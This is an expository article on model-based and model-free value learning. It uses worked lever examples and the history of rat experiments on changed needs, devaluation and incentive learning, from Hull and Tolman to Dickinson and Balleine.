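# Model-based and model-free value learning when needs change

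## What an agent stores when it learns what to do

Model-based and model-free value learning are two ways for an agent, such as a rat in a maze, a person choosing lunch or a computer program playing a game, to find out which actions are worth taking. In model-free learning, the agent keeps a running score for each action, based on the rewards that action has brought in the past. In model-based learning, it records what each action leads to and works out a score when it has to choose. Both labels come from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act so as to gain reward, but the disagreement behind them is older. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) traces it to a dispute in the first half of the twentieth century between psychologists who explained a rat's progress through a maze by links between stimuli and responses, and Edward Tolman, who thought the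 rat had a mental map.

While an agent's needs stay the same, an observer may be unable to tell the two methods apart, since both tend to settle on the most rewarding action. A change of need can expose the difference. A rat that was hungry yesterday and is thirsty today faces the same levers, and each still delivers what it did before, but the best one to press may have changed. Whether the rat presses the best lever on the first try depends on what it stored during training.

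A *situation* is any set of circumstances that the agent can recognise, such as a junction in a maze or a chamber with a lever in the wall. Technical writing calls this a "state", which is easy to confuse with the agent's *motivational state*. A motivational state, or *need*, is an internal condition, such as hunger or thirst, that sets how much each outcome is worth at present. An *action* is something the agent can do in a situation. An *outcome* is the specific thing that the action produces, such as a food pellet or a mouthful of sugar solution, and its *utility* is what that thing is worth to the agent in its current need. In the formulas below, *reward* is a number, the utility of whatever the agent has just received. Everyday speech uses "reward" for the pellet itself, which obscures the fact that the same pellet yields less reward once a rat has eaten its fill.

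### The parts of a world model

*Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) divides an agent's model of its world into transitions, outcomes and utilities. Transitions are the probabilities that a given action will take the agent from one situation to another, such as the probability that turning right in room A leads to room B. Outcomes are the things the agent encounters that matter to it, such as a particular food at one spot in a maze. Each outcome has a utility, a single number for how desirable it is. Transitions and outcomes together are usually called a *forward model*, the agent's learned knowledge of which situations and outcomes follow each action.

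Closing a door in the maze changes a transition, and replacing the pellets with sugar solution changes an outcome. Depriving the rat of water for a day changes only the utilities, since the doors and the food behind them stay the same. In *A normative perspective on motivation*, Niv, Joel and Dayan build this distinction into their definition of motivation as a mapping from outcomes to utilities. The mapping is like a table with a row for every outcome and a column for every need, where becoming thirsty means reading the utilities from a different column.

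Reinforcement learning usually merges outcomes and utilities into one function that assigns a reward to each situation, as Daw and colleagues point out. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, by Kool, Cushman and Gershman, describes a world model in this merged form, with a transition function and a reward function. The merged form is adequate for many purposes, but an agent that has learned only "left lever, reward 1.0" has no record of the pellet. It could still plan a way round a closed door, so it would count as model-based in the usual sense, but it would adjust to thirst no better than an agent with no model. An agent can adjust to a new need without retraining only if it has stored which outcome it gets separately from how much that outcome is worth.

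### Two formulas and two levers

The simplest model-free method stores one number, Q(a), for each action a. After each try the agent nudges that number towards the reward r that it has just received:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

The term in brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between the reward the agent received and the reward it expected. The learning rate α, a fraction between 0 and 1, sets how much of this gap each experience closes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reinforcement Learning* entry describes how the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 used this kind of learning from error to explain classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event signals another.

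Q(a) is a *cached value*, a stored number for the long-run worth of an action. The agent learns it from past reward, but it doesn't record which outcome produced that reward. In a single-step task, the long-run worth is just the next reward. When reward arrives only after a series of actions, the agent needs a longer chain of learning, and relearning takes longer too. The advantage of caching is that choosing takes little computation, because the agent just looks up one number per action and takes the highest.

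For the same one-step choice, a model-based agent computes

V(a, need) = Σ P(outcome | a) × utility(outcome, need)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes that the action might produce. P(outcome | a) is the probability of each outcome given the action, and it comes from the forward model. The utility comes from the column for the current need. The agent need not store V at all, because it can work it out afresh at each choice.

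Suppose a chamber has two levers. The left always delivers a pellet and the right always delivers sugar solution. To a hungry agent, a pellet is worth 1.0 and the solution 0.6. To a thirsty agent, they are worth 0 and 1.0. The agent trains while hungry and presses each lever twenty times, with a learning rate of 0.2 and cached values that start at zero. The first pellet raises the left lever's value to 0.2, the second to 0.36, and the third to about 0.49. After twenty presses of each lever, the left lever's value is 0.99 and the right lever's is 0.59.

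| | Left lever (pellets) | Right lever (sugar solution) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the outcome, hungry | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Utility of the outcome, thirsty | 0 | 1.0 |
| Cached value after hungry training | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Cached value at the first thirsty choice | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Model-based value, hungry | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Model-based value at the first thirsty choice | 0 | 1.0 |

When the agent is hungry, both methods favour the left lever. Suppose it then becomes thirsty. Need affects the cached values only through r, and no new r has arrived, so the values don't change and the model-free agent still goes left, to a pellet it doesn't need. The model-based agent multiplies the same probabilities by the utilities for thirst and goes right.

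A model-free agent cannot work out new values from its cached ones when its needs change, because the cached values don't record which outcome produced them. If a third lever delivered a pellet on six presses out of ten, its cached value under hunger would hover around 0.6, the same as that of the lever that delivers sugar solution every time. Under thirst the sugar lever is worth 1.0 and the pellet lever nothing, but the agent cannot tell them apart from two equal numbers. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) makes the general point that model-free predictions contain only value. A sudden change in the individual's condition therefore leaves them unchanged until new experience corrects them.

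The model-based agent succeeds only if it already knows the thirsty utilities, and much of the later evidence depends on whether this condition holds. The example supplied these utilities, but a real animal must learn them, perhaps by drinking sugar solution on an earlier thirsty day, or have them already, perhaps through some inborn link between thirst and wet things. If it has met pellets and solution only when hungry, the thirsty column may be blank. An agent with a perfect forward model and a blank column has to guess, and if it uses the hungry figures it will press left, just as the model-free agent does. Dayan and Berridge illustrate the difficulty with rats that know an intensely salty solution only as something disgusting. When these rats first become short of salt, they have no experience of salt tasting good to draw on.

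An animal can fill such gaps by consuming an outcome in a given motivational state and learning what it is worth in that state, which psychologists call *incentive learning*. Experiments have tested whether animals need this step or know the new utility without it.

### Why the test withholds the outcome

To find out which method an animal is using, experimenters change an outcome's utility after training. This is called *revaluation*, or *devaluation* when the utility is lowered. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, by Daw, Niv and Dayan, describes a typical procedure. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to collect a pellet. The experimenters then lower the pellet's value, either by letting the rats eat pellets before the test or by pairing pellets with illness. Finally, the rats get access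 to the lever again, but no pellets arrive. This *extinction test* is meant to show only what the rats had learned before it began.

The two levers show why a test of an animal's interest in pellets has to withhold them. Suppose two model-free agents have had the training described above. One is still hungry, the other is now thirsty, and each always presses the lever with the higher cached value. If the levers keep delivering, the thirsty agent presses left and gets a pellet worth nothing to it. Over three presses, the left lever's value drops from 0.99 to 0.79, then to 0.63, then to 0.51, which is below the right lever's 0.59. On the fourth press the agent goes right, finds that the sugar solution now yields a reward of 1.0, and stays there. The hungry agent keeps pressing left. Over more than a few presses, an observer would see the thirsty agent working for sugar solution and the hungry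 one working for pellets, as two model-based agents would.

At a learning rate of 0.2, the difference is visible only in the first three presses, whereas at 0.02 it would be visible in the first twenty-six. An experimenter does not know the animal's learning rate, and so cannot say in advance how many early presses to use as evidence.

If neither lever delivers anything, every press brings a reward of zero, whether the agent is hungry or thirsty. The two model-free agents therefore go through the same series of values and make the same presses, whatever the learning rate. With model-based agents, the hungry one goes left on the first press and the thirsty one goes right, as long as the thirsty one knows its utilities.

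Extinction does not stop all learning, though. In the example, the left lever's value falls from 0.99 to 0.51 over three presses even in the hungry agent, because the lever no longer produces an outcome. A drop in pressing during the test therefore does not by itself show an effect of devaluation. The evidence is the difference between these animals and a second group that is also tested without outcomes but has not undergone the devaluation. Daw and colleagues describe this comparison in their chapter on the basal ganglia.

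If a thirsty animal switches at once to the sugar lever in extinction, a single cached value per action, learned under hunger, cannot explain it. Continued pressing for pellets is harder to interpret. The animal may be acting on cached values, or it may have a good forward model but not know what pellets are worth when it is thirsty. Experimenters can try to separate these explanations by letting the animal consume both outcomes while thirsty, away from the levers, before the test. The animal then learns what each outcome is worth when it is thirsty, but the cached values of the levers don't change because it hasn't pressed them.

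Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* if it changes when its outcome's utility changes, or when its link to the outcome does. In Dolan and Dayan's example of a changed link, goal-directed pressing declines if pellets become just as available without pressing as with it. An action is a *habit* if it persists in an extinction test although its outcome has lost its utility. Both terms describe behaviour without specifying what produces it. The view that habits reflect model-free values is, as Kool and colleagues say, a central tenet of modern theory, but it remains a hypothesis about mechanism that a devaluation test alone cannot settle.

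Pairing pellets with illness is aimed at one outcome, but a shift of need such as thirst changes the worth of many outcomes at once. It may also make the animal press more or less at everything, whatever it stands to gain. Niv and colleagues propose an effect of this sort, in which a need energises habitual actions regardless of their outcomes. The rate of pressing on a single lever can reflect both this general change and a change in utility. A choice between two levers with different outcomes is easier to interpret, because a general change in vigour should affect both levers, while a change in utilities can reverse which one the animal presses more.

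Valentin and colleagues used a design of this kind with people, in an experiment that Dolan and Dayan review. The participants learned two actions, each of which produced a different food, and then ate one of the foods until they would take no more. In extinction, they selectively reduced the action that had produced that food. A general loss of appetite would not explain this. The participants also knew the food's new utility, because they had just tasted it while sated on it.

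## Rats trained under one need and tested under another, 1930 to 1968

Psychologists were testing rats under changed needs in the 1930s, long before anyone wrote about cached values or forward models. Clark Hull, at Yale, thought that reward strengthens habits and that a need supplies the energy for whatever habits an animal has. By "habit" he meant a learned link between a stimulus and a response, whether or not the response would persist after the reward was devalued. Tolman, at Berkeley, thought instead that a rat learns where things are and uses this knowledge when it later needs one of them.

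Hull's central formula was

E = D × H

H is the strength of the habit, D is the drive, and E, the "reaction potential", is the strength of the resulting tendency to respond. In EBSCO's summary of the theory, learning happens through the reinforcement that comes from satisfying a drive. D is a *general drive*. Hunger and thirst both contribute to it, and it invigorates whatever the animal tends to do, regardless of the outcome the action brings.

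In the chamber with pellets on the left lever and sugar solution on the right, suppose training under hunger has produced habit strengths of 0.8 and 0.5. If D is 2, the reaction potentials are 1.6 and 1.0. If the rat becomes thirsty and D falls to 1, they are 0.8 and 0.5, and if D rises to 3, they are 2.4 and 1.5. Thirst can make the rat press more or less, but the left lever has the higher reaction potential at every positive value of D. Verplanck and Hayes, in *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*, point out that Hull's 1943 theory covered the laws relating drive (D) to deprivation only in some casual remarks. It was therefore hard to predict whether a day without water should produce more drive than a day without food.

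Hull gave needs a second role. Hunger and thirst feel different, and he thought that these sensations could serve as cues, just as a light or a buzzer can. If 0.3 of the left lever's 0.8 depends on the sensation of hunger, the rat loses that part when it is thirsty and presses less. This is a *generalisation decrement*, a drop in responding because the test situation differs from training. Because the sensations are cues, a rat with experience of both needs can also learn a different response to each. But neither role explains how a rat that has only been hungry in a maze could go straight to the water there on the first day it is thirsty.

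There was good evidence that deprivation energises behaviour. In 1951 Yamaguchi trained five groups of rats to press a lever for food, each at a fixed level of hunger, and then stopped the food. Rats that had gone 3 hours without eating pressed an average of 14.9 more times before giving up, compared with 24.4 times for those at 24 hours and 40.0 for those at 72 hours. Each group was as hungry in the test as in training, so a change in internal cues cannot explain the differences, though the hungrier rats may have formed stronger habits during training. Cotton found in 1953 that rats ran faster down an alley the longer they had gone without food, but the effect nearly vanished when he left out the trials on which they stopped to sniff or did something else. Hunger seems to have worked mainly by keeping the rats from getting distracted. The two theories disagree about what happens when the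 kind of need changes, which neither experiment tested.

### What Tolman meant by expecting food

Tolman's theory was harder to state precisely. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, admitted that earlier versions of it sounded much like Hull's. If "this rat expects food at location L" means only that a hungry rat will run down the path it has practised, then an expectation is just a response tendency. They proposed a stricter definition, in which a rat expects food at L if, when the practised path is blocked, it takes another path that points directly at L.

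They tested this with 56 rats. Each rat ran five times to a food box by a roundabout route, and then found the route blocked and twelve long paths fanning out from a round table. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 took the path that ended four inches from the old entrance to the food box. An even spread over the twelve paths would have put four or five rats there. Only 9 per cent took the two paths closest to the one they had practised. But a lamp stood just behind the food box during both training and the test, so the rats may have headed for the light. The three psychologists replied that only five rats took the neighbouring paths, which faced the lamp at similar angles. Their reply is reasonable, but moving the lamp would have been a better test.

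The same paper explains why a need can reveal knowledge without creating it. A person who believes there is bread in the kitchen but doesn't want any won't go and get it, yet still believes it is there. Likewise, a sated rat may know where the food is and not go to it.

Tolman's "cognitive map" and a forward model make the same prediction about a change of need. However, Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that interpreting Tolman's 1948 article through later psychology badly distorts its meaning. Reading the map as an early forward model is an interpretation of this kind.

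### One route for food and another for water

Hull tested the idea of drive as a cue in 1933. His rats had to take one route to a goal box on hungry days, when it held food, and a different route to the same box on thirsty days, when it held water. They learned this slowly. A map of where food and water are would not have helped them, because both were in the same place. But they could learn two habits, turning one way at the junction when they felt hungry and the other way when they felt thirsty.

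In *Motivation and Learning*, Leeper (1935) reported seven experiments, most of them in mazes, in which rats had to choose one route under one motive and another route under a second. He alternated the motives irregularly from day to day, so a rat could not succeed by simply switching sides each day. In his main arrangement food and water were in different places, and his rats learned much faster than Hull's. Tolman's theory predicts this, since a rat's map of the maze could now distinguish where food was from where water was. But the two laboratories used different mazes, so the difference in speed is weak evidence on its own.

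Both experiments show that rats can tell hunger from thirst and act on the difference. But every rat had already found food while hungry and water while thirsty, so the experiments cannot show that a rat works out where to go from what it needs. A model-free agent could do as well by treating "junction, hungry" and "junction, thirsty" as two situations and caching separate values for each.

### Food that a thirsty rat has no use for

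In a stricter test, experimenters leave something in the maze that the rat doesn't need during training, called an *irrelevant incentive*, and create the need for it only afterwards. If the rat then goes straight to the incentive, it must have learned the location without needing what was there. This is a form of *latent learning*, which does not show in behaviour until there is a use for it.

The term "latent learning" comes from a 1929 experiment by Hugh Blodgett, which Stouffer (2006) describes in *The Neurobiology of Latent Learning in the Rat using Salt Appetite*. Blodgett let hungry and thirsty rats explore a maze with no food in it. After he put wet mash at the end, they needed only one trial to do almost as well as rats that had found mash there from the start. The experiment changed the outcome while keeping the need the same, and followers of Hull could explain the result through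 habit and drive. Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, quotes Meehl and MacCorquodale's version of this explanation. During the unrewarded trials, the rat forms a slightly stronger habit of taking the correct path than of entering a blind alley, and once it has found food, the maze itself arouses extra drive. Drive multiplies habit strength, so if the two habits have strengths of 0.12 and 0.10, raising drive from 1 to 5 widens the gap between the two response tendencies from 0.02 to 0.10. This account explains the sudden drop in errors without assuming that the rat has learned a map of the maze.

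Jensen's own results give some support to explanations of this kind. Rats that had explored a maze for six hours later reached food in it more directly than rats that had not. The advantage disappeared in two further experiments in which the maze had no blind alleys during exploration. The rats that explored the maze in the first experiment may have learned mostly to avoid blind alleys.

An experiment by Spence and Lippitt in the 1940s is much harder to explain this way. Their Y-shaped maze had food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. The rats had eaten and drunk their fill before each session, and their only reward for running was to return to a cage with other rats. They had four trials a day for seven days, two to each side. Spence and Lippitt then made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first trial after this change, the hungry rats tended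 to go left and the thirsty ones right. Both groups had the same training, so they should have had the same habits, and multiplying those habits by any amount of drive would make both groups favour the same side. Internal cues don't explain the difference either, because no rat had been hungry or thirsty in the maze before.

The results were different when the rats were thirsty during training. Spence and Lippitt ran thirsty rats in a similar maze, again with food in one arm and water in the other. When these rats were hungry and no longer thirsty, they kept going to the water. In a test Walker published in 1948, twenty thirsty rats passed food on their runs. When Walker later made them hungry, they gave no sign of having learned where the food was.

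Thistlethwaite's 1951 review of latent learning listed 76 references. According to Jensen, Thistlethwaite sorted the experiments into four types. In two of them, rats got to know a maze before food appeared in it, and most results showed that this helped. In the other two, experimenters changed the rats' need, starting either with sated rats or with rats that were hungry or thirsty for something else. Jensen calls the results of these last two types "highly contradictory".

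### Why the results conflicted

Tolman proposed that strong motivation narrows a rat's map of its surroundings. A rat with little or no need learns its surroundings broadly, while a very thirsty rat learns little beyond the path to water. Repeating one path many times has a similar effect. On this view, Walker's rats did not know where the food was because they had been too thirsty to notice it.

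Another possibility is that thirsty rats do learn where the food is, but the test doesn't reveal it. After training under thirst, the arm with water has a high cached value and the arm with food has a low one. On the first hungry trial, these values may outweigh whatever the rat knows about the food, so choosing the water arm doesn't show that the rat is ignorant of the food's location. Training sated rats with equal trials to each side leaves the two arms with about equal cached values, so even a little knowledge of where the food is can tip the choice.

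Hunger and thirst are also difficult to separate. Verplanck and Hayes found that rats without water eat less and that rats without food drink little. A rat on a thirst schedule may therefore be somewhat hungry as well, unless the experimenter makes sure it has eaten enough, and the food in the maze may not be as irrelevant to it as the experimenter assumes. Experiments that seem to use the same switch of need could differ a good deal in how hungry or thirsty the rats were.

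Later evidence counts against the strongest version of Tolman's explanation. In one experiment in *Learning about water by hungry rats*, hungry rats found food and water on alternate trials. Removing the water temporarily disrupted their performance on the trials that had provided it, which should not have happened if the water had meant nothing to them. The study concludes that hungry rats can learn about water even when their drive is strong, provided they also receive food in the same situation. Strong need may still narrow what a rat learns, but it doesn't prevent all learning about other things.

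### A lever that used to give salt

In 1968 Krieckhaus and Wolf avoided most of these problems by using a need for sodium. Spector (2015) describes their experiment in *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*. Six groups of thirsty rats learned to press a lever for a drink. Three groups got solutions of different sodium salts, one got potassium chloride, one calcium chloride and one plain water. The experimenters then depleted all six groups of sodium, gave them as much water as they wanted, and let them press the lever again, which now delivered nothing.

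The rats that had worked for a sodium salt pressed two to three times as much as the others, regardless of which sodium salt it was. They had never been short of sodium before, and they could not taste any during the test.

Hull's principles cannot account for this. A general drive should have raised pressing in all six groups, since all were short of sodium. The sensation of sodium need could not have been a cue for pressing, because no rat had felt it during training. Any generalisation decrement from the change of state should also have been about the same in every group.

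Krieckhaus and Wolf also checked whether salty water had left the lever with a higher cached value because it was a better drink for a thirsty rat. They trained two more groups, one with sodium chloride and one with water, and tested them without depleting them of sodium. Neither group pressed more than the depleted rats that had never worked for sodium. Khavari and Eisman repeated the experiment in 1971 and added sucrose, which rats like. Stouffer reports that training with sucrose did not make rats keep pressing longer if they lacked none of the drinks. Rats persisted only when they were deprived of what the lever had given them.

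The design may also explain why this experiment worked when Walker's had not. A thirsty rat can run past food without paying attention to it, but it could hardly miss the salt in the water it was drinking. There was also only one lever, so no other response had gained a higher value during training.

Dayan and Berridge count the experiment among many in which rats that newly need sodium act on what they had already learned about where salt comes from. Later researchers extended this work to cues for salt that rats had avoided because it was so strong.

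To use what they knew about the lever, the rats also had to value sodium in a state they had never been in. Rats seem to be born with this ability. In an earlier experiment by one of Wolf's students, which Spector also describes, sodium-depleted rats were given a salt solution for the first time and licked it vigorously within seconds. They did the same for sodium bicarbonate but hardly licked potassium or calcium chloride. Rats know the taste of sodium from ordinary laboratory food, but these rats had had no chance to learn that it relieves a deficiency. Rats may need incentive learning before they value a food pellet in a new state.

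## From hunger to thirst at the lever, 1983 to 1995

Krieckhaus and Wolf's rats, as soon as they were short of sodium, pressed a lever that had once given them salt, which suggests that they remembered what the lever did. Anthony Dickinson, a psychologist at Cambridge, cast doubt on this in work he began with D. J. Nicholas in 1983. The essay *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* gives a simplified description. Rats received salt solution and plain water equally often in the same chamber. Half of them got the salt solution by pressing a lever and the water without pressing, while the other half got the water by pressing and the salt solution without pressing. Later, when the rats were short of sodium and the lever delivered nothing, the two groups pressed it equally often. If the rats had known what the lever did, those that had pressed it for salt should have pressed more.

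The rats' pressing still depended on their need for sodium and on how much salt they had previously tasted in the chamber. They may have learned only that salt turned up there, which is *Pavlovian* learning, or classical conditioning, and does not depend on what the animal does. A rat that needs salt may become excited in a chamber that signals salt, and pressing the lever is the obvious thing to do there. Krieckhaus and Wolf's result still shows that rats can value sodium the first time they need it. But with only one lever and one outcome, an experimenter cannot tell whether the rat knows what the lever produces.

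### A lever, a chain and two outcomes

In 1989 Dickinson and G. R. Dawson reported an experiment that did separate the two kinds of knowledge. They trained hungry rats in a chamber with a lever to press and a chain to pull. For some rats, the lever earned sugar solution and the chain earned food pellets. For the others, the rewards were swapped. They then made the rats thirsty and counted how often they pressed the lever in an extinction test.

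The rats also received pellets and solution for free, with the lever and chain removed. Some got them on days when they were thirsty and others on days when they were hungry. This gave four kinds of rat:

| What the lever had delivered | When the rat had the free pellets and solution | Lever pressing when thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar solution | Thirsty | Relatively high |
| Pellets | Thirsty | Lower |
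| Sugar solution | Hungry | Lower |
| Pellets | Hungry | Lower |

In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) report that thirsty rats pressed the lever more for the solution than for pellets only if they had previously consumed both while thirsty. Otherwise, the outcome the lever had delivered made no difference to how much they pressed.

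Cached values cannot explain this pattern, since none of the rats had pressed the lever while thirsty before the test. The rats received the free pellets and solution before training in one version of the experiment and after training in another. The result was the same, so the tasting does not seem to have worked by changing how the rats learned to press.

The chain controlled for the Pavlovian explanation. If a rat has only a lever that delivers solution, it comes to associate the chamber with solution, and when thirsty it may press more because it is excited to be there. With both a lever and a chain, every rat had received pellets and solution in the same chamber, so any excitement the chamber aroused should have been the same whether the lever had earned pellets or solution.

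This control does not rule out that the sight of the lever had become a signal for whatever the lever delivered. But need seems to change the effect of a Pavlovian signal even if the animal has never tasted the outcome in that state. *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (Dickinson and Balleine, 1994) treats this as a basic difference between signals and actions. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) cites an earlier study by Dickinson and Dawson, in which signals that hungry rats had learned to associate with a nutritious drink also motivated them when they were thirsty. If the lever had worked as a signal of this kind, the rats that had tasted the solution only when hungry should have pressed for it too.

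In a further experiment, Dickinson and Dawson tested whether the rats only needed some experience of being thirsty in the chamber, or of finding something wet there. Some rats received only sugar solution while thirsty, and others only water. Later pressing depended on what the lever had delivered only in the rats that had received the solution. The rats therefore had to learn about the particular outcome of their action.

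To adjust to a new need, an agent must therefore know both what an action produces and what that outcome is worth under that need. The rats that had tasted the outcomes only when hungry were like the agent with a blank column for thirst, so their failure to switch is only weak evidence of model-free learning.

According to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, however, Shipley and Colwill reported in 1996 that tasting was not necessary when rats were switched from hunger to thirst. They had used a weaker sugar solution, and Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they tried a weaker one. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that weak sugar solution tastes much like water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty, so the rats already knew its worth. This explanation came after the fact, but it fits the experiment with free water, in which rats did not learn the worth of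 a stronger solution from knowing the worth of water.

### When thirsty rats become hungry

Switching rats from thirst to hunger gave a different result. In 1990 Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained thirsty rats to press a lever for either sugar solution or salt water, then tested them hungry in extinction. The rats that had worked for sugar pressed more than those that had worked for salt water, even though they had had no separate chance to taste the sugar solution while hungry. The difference disappeared when the rats were short of sodium as well as hungry, as expected if salt water had also become more valuable to them.

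Because each rat had only one lever, the chamber could again have been responsible for the result. This was a real possibility, because Dickinson and Balleine found that a signal for sugar raised lever pressing more than a signal for salt water did when the rats were hungry, but not when they were thirsty. They therefore repeated the experiment with a lever and a chain, one for each outcome. The hungry rats still pressed the lever more if it had delivered sugar, while rats tested while thirsty showed no such difference.

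Dickinson and Balleine attributed the asymmetry between the two switches to the different effects of water and food deprivation. Niv, Dayan and Joel (2014), in *The Effects of Motivation on Extensively Trained Behavior*, explain that rats kept short of water gradually become short of food too. A thirsty rat that drinks sugar solution during training can therefore learn what sugar is worth to a hungry rat. On this explanation, both switches require incentive learning, but rats switched from thirst to hunger have already had it during training.

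However, the measurements in *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* don't show an asymmetry in the right direction. Over 21 hours, rats without water ate 57 per cent of their normal amount, but rats without food drank only 41 per cent of theirs. The thirsty rats also had a hidden need for food, and the hungry rats had a hidden need for water. Thirsty rats that drank for an hour then ate about 6 grams of food in the next hour, compared with 1.6 grams for thirsty rats given nothing. Hungry rats that ate for an hour then drank 10.5 grams of water, compared with 1.3 grams for hungry rats given nothing.

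The explanation could still hold if these two hidden needs arise in different ways. A rat with no dry food to wash down may need less water and become thirsty only when it eats. A rat without water eats too little but still uses up energy, so its food deficit grows each day. This is a conjecture, which researchers could test directly by keeping thirsty rats well nourished during training and seeing whether they then needed to taste sugar while hungry.

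### Switching between need and satiety

Rats also need to taste an outcome in their new state when the same need becomes weaker or stronger, not just when thirst replaces hunger. In work published in 1992, Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets and then let some of them eat their fill of ordinary food. The sated rats pressed as often as the hungry ones unless they had previously eaten pellets when not hungry. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, report a matching result for the opposite switch. Rats that had learned to press for a new food while sated did not press more when hungry unless they had already eaten that food while hungry.

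Lopez and colleagues looked for the same effect when thirsty rats became sated. For six days, 32 rats alternated between a day with free access to water and a day of thirst. Half tasted a flavoured sugary solution on the thirsty days and half on the other days. All then learned to press a lever for this solution while thirsty. For the test, half of each group stayed thirsty and half drank as much water as they wanted. The rats then had a half-hour extinction test, followed by a session in which the lever delivered the solution again. The results below are percentages of each group's presses in its last training session.

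| Tasted the solution when | Tested when | Presses with no solution | Presses once the solution returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sated | Sated | 40% | 71% |
| Thirsty | Sated | 107% | 77% |
| Sated | Thirsty | 66% | 96% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% | 85% |

The sated rats that had tasted the solution only when thirsty pressed the lever for half an hour at about their training rate, although they got nothing for it. They seem to have pressed more than the rats that were still thirsty, but with eight rats per group, this difference could be chance. The reliable result is that rats that had tasted the solution when sated, and were sated again, pressed less than the other three groups.

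When the solution returned, both sated groups pressed less than the thirsty ones, relative to their training. The solution was worth less to a sated rat, even if the rat had not known this beforehand. All the rats were now tasting it in their current state, so the earlier tasting made no clear difference.

Lopez and colleagues then gave 24 rats a lever and a chain that produced different solutions. Each rat had tasted one solution when thirsty and the other when sated. Once sated, the rats favoured the action whose solution they had tasted only when thirsty. Neither a general loss of energy nor the chamber would have made them favour one action over the other, so they must have combined what they knew about which action produced which solution with what they knew about each solution's value.

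Lopez and Paredes-Olay's own experiments used the opposite switch, from satiety to thirst. Hull's theory predicts that thirst should increase pressing in every rat, because it raises general drive. In the extinction test, pressing rose only in rats that had tasted the solution while thirsty. Thirsty rats that had tasted it only when sated pressed no more than rats that were still sated. When pressing was rewarded again, both thirsty groups pressed substantially more than the sated ones.

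Needs other than hunger and thirst produce the same pattern. Lopez and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which Hendersen and Graham trained rats in a hot room to avoid a heat lamp. When the room was cold, the lamp should have been welcome, but the rats kept avoiding it unless they had already felt its warmth in the cold. Burton and Balleine list similar findings for sexual rewards and for outcomes whose value changes under drugs.

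### What a rat learns by tasting

The rats in these experiments seem to learn what an outcome is worth in a particular state, rather than one value for all states. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, tasting the solution when sated had no detectable effect on rats that were thirsty in the test. If these rats had simply learned that the solution was poor, they should have pressed less in both states. In Revusky's 1968 study, which Lopez and colleagues cite, rats instead preferred a flavour they had drunk when very thirsty over one they had drunk when less thirsty, whether or not they were thirsty when they chose. But Revusky measured what rats drank when the flavours were in front of them, not how hard they would work for a flavour they could not taste.

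On one account, a rat learns what an outcome is worth by noticing how much it enjoys the taste. The enjoyment depends on the rat's need at the time, and the rat remembers the two together. Lopez and colleagues found this idea attractive because hungry rats show stronger mouth and tongue movements of acceptance when they taste nutritious solutions, and rats short of sodium do the same for salt. They knew of no direct evidence of this kind for thirst. Burton and Balleine similarly hold that a rat values an outcome by linking its taste and texture to the emotional response that comes with consuming it. In a later computational account, tasting instead reduces the rat's uncertainty about the outcome's worth.

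An animal may have to learn that drinks are good when it is thirsty. Burton and Balleine cite experiments in which young rats first deprived of food did not look for it unless they had already eaten while hungry. The same was true of water and thirst. An adult rat's knowledge of what it needs may depend on early experience that experimenters rarely see, although the need for salt seems to be an exception.

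### Lever presses and the last step to the food

In Balleine's 1992 experiments, rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the food magazine. A change of need affected flap pushing at once, but it affected lever pressing only after the rats had tasted the food in their new state. Rats trained hungry and then tested sated, with no experience of the pellets when sated, kept pressing the lever but rarely pushed the flap. Rats trained sated and then tested hungry pressed slowly but often pushed the flap.

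Smell or some other feature of the flap might have caused the difference. In 1995, Balleine and three colleagues removed the flap and had rats perform two actions in a fixed order for a pellet, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain. Once the rats were sated, they immediately performed the second action less often, but they cut back on the first only if they had previously eaten pellets while sated.

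Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found the same pattern when they used illness to lower the outcome's worth. They trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform the two actions for water, and then for sugar solution in a single session. Half of the rats received an injection that made them ill right after this session, and the other half received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. In extinction the next day, the rats that had become ill right after the session performed the later action less often than the others, but both groups performed the earlier one equally often. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after the illness also performed the earlier action less often.

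*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* retells a similar experience Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt sick only when he got close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. He had still gone looking for watermelon after the illness because he had not yet found out that he no longer liked it.

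These findings may also settle a disagreement about whether rats must taste a food again before its new value affects their actions. In the early 1990s, Robert Rescorla trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. After one of the foods was paired with illness once, the rats performed the action that had produced it less often, without tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues point out that Rescorla's chambers had no flap, so the lever and the chain were the last things a rat had to operate before reaching the food. When Balleine's group removed the flap from their own chambers, a change of need also affected lever pressing directly.

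The difference between the two actions is a problem for the simple model-based formula. Both actions lead to the same outcome, and the formula gives that outcome only one utility for each need. If the utility falls, both actions should lose value, and if the rat does not yet know the new utility, neither value should change.

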